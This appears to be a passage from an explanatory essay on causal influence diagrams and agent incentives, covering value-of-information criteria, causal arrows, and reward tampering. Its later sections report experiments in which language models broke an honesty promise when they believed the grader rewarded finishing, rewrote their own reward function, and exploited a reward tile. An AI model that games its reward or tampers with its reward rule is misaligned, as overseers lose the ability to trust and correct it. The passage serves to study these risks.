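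The coin construction fails with several decisions because a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose D should copy a coin X, and a later decision D′ passes the copy on to the payoff. If D′ can learn X in another way, the full payoff is achievable even if D ignores X. Van Merwijk and colleagues prevent this by giving D′ a task of its own. A chance node holds a string of random bits, and D determines which bit D′ sees. D′ must then name a position and state the bit there. The payoff is 1 if the stated bit is correct, plus 1 if the named position matches X. Since D′ sees only the bit at the position D picked, reliably earning both points requires D to pick the position that matches X, which D can't do reliably without seeing X. If further decisions lie along the paths, each gets a task of this kind. The proof solves the resulting tree of tasks from the last decision backwards.

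They apply the result to a system that receives orders from a human. Each order can be worth observing because it carries information about the reward.

Solubility is a demanding condition, as the example of the agent that can alter its rule shows. The diagram is not soluble as drawn, because the agent doesn't see Θ2 at A2, which leaves the trail A1 → Θ2 → Θ3 → R3 open. It becomes soluble if the agent sees the rule in force. Once Θ\* is included, the agent must also remember what it did, because a rule that rewards only diamonds may come from the user or from the agent having stepped on both numbers, and only the user's correction reveals what the user wants.

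Van Merwijk and colleagues leave the tests for responding and controlling to future work. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (2024) addresses observation in the remaining diagrams.

### What the arrows have to mean

The introduction reversed the arrow between weather and forecast without changing any joint probability. Both versions give the commuter 83, so either will do for choosing a policy, but they give different values for controlling the forecast. With the arrow from weather to forecast, the commuter's best option is to make the forecast perfect, which is worth 88. With the arrow reversed, the calculation sets every forecast to "fair", which makes the chance of a dry day 0.63 / 0.69, or 0.913, and leaving the umbrella at home worth 91.3. This second value is wrong because changing the forecast does not change the weather.

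Heckerman and Shachter drew this distinction in general in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995). Ordinary influence diagrams are adequate for making decisions, because the expected utility of a decision depends only on the probabilities of its outcomes, but they are not adequate for representing causes. Suppose you bet on a fair coin, and whoever tosses it doesn't know your bet. You win with probability 1/2 whichever side you bet on, so the diagram needs no arrow from the bet to winning. But whichever way the coin lands, your bet determines whether you win.

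Heckerman and Shachter define cause through such comparisons. A variable is unresponsive to a decision if, in every possible state of the world, it has the same value whatever the decision maker does. The causes of a variable are a minimal set of variables that accounts for all its responses to the available decisions. If a doctor's recommendation affects recovery only through whether the patient takes the drug, taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. They also describe a stricter "canonical form" for influence diagrams that represents causes better.

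Beyond canonical form, Everitt, Carey and colleagues require every arrow to be causal, including those upstream of the decision. Suppose the agent's action completely determines the next rule. An analyst could then replace the arrow Θ2 → R2 with one from A1 to R2. The reward table would still be right for every action, and everything that responds to the action would still be downstream of it, as canonical form requires. But the path through Θ2 would be gone, so the test would wrongly show no reason for the agent to control the rule. Only the test for observing works without causal arrows.

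Leaving out an arrow is thus a strong claim that one variable cannot directly influence another. Designers can often justify such claims for parts they build themselves, such as the reward program's inputs, but it is harder to be sure that an agent's rule has no effect on the people around the agent.

### If the trained system is not a maximiser

The criteria describe optimal policies, but training may not produce one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner's point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all. Such a model would not act in order to change its reward rule.

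Everitt, Hutter and colleagues reply by limiting their claim. They argue that instrumental goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, though such systems may not need advanced causal reasoning, since they can often do something well before they understand it. They consider only whether the training objective rewards tampering, not whether the trained system pursues that objective. The reply is reasonable, but it makes a diagram less reassuring, because a system with no incentive to alter its rule might still do so by accident or out of habit.

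Recent experiments test how closely trained systems match the assumption. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a language model on invented documents about what its grader rewards, in effect changing its belief about the rule, and measured how its behaviour changed. They used versions saved during the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one task the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if they said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. So reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to the rule it believes is in force, which brings it closer to the assumption in the diagram.

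There is less evidence of agents altering a rule than of agents following one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, after training that might not arise naturally, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it.

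Other agents fall well short of maximising reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran language models on small grids designed to test safety. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth over one reward tile instead of completing laps. This resembled an exploit but earned an average of only 9.4 out of a possible 50 or so, while a model that completed the laps earned 24.1. On another grid, that second model let itself be shut down, as the designers wanted, but only because it mistook the shutdown tile for something to collect. A diagram could not have predicted either result, because neither came from an incentive. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, that reward rose, but performance on the hidden safety measure did not improve and sometimes got worse. The models settled early on strategies that earned some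 reward and stopped exploring.
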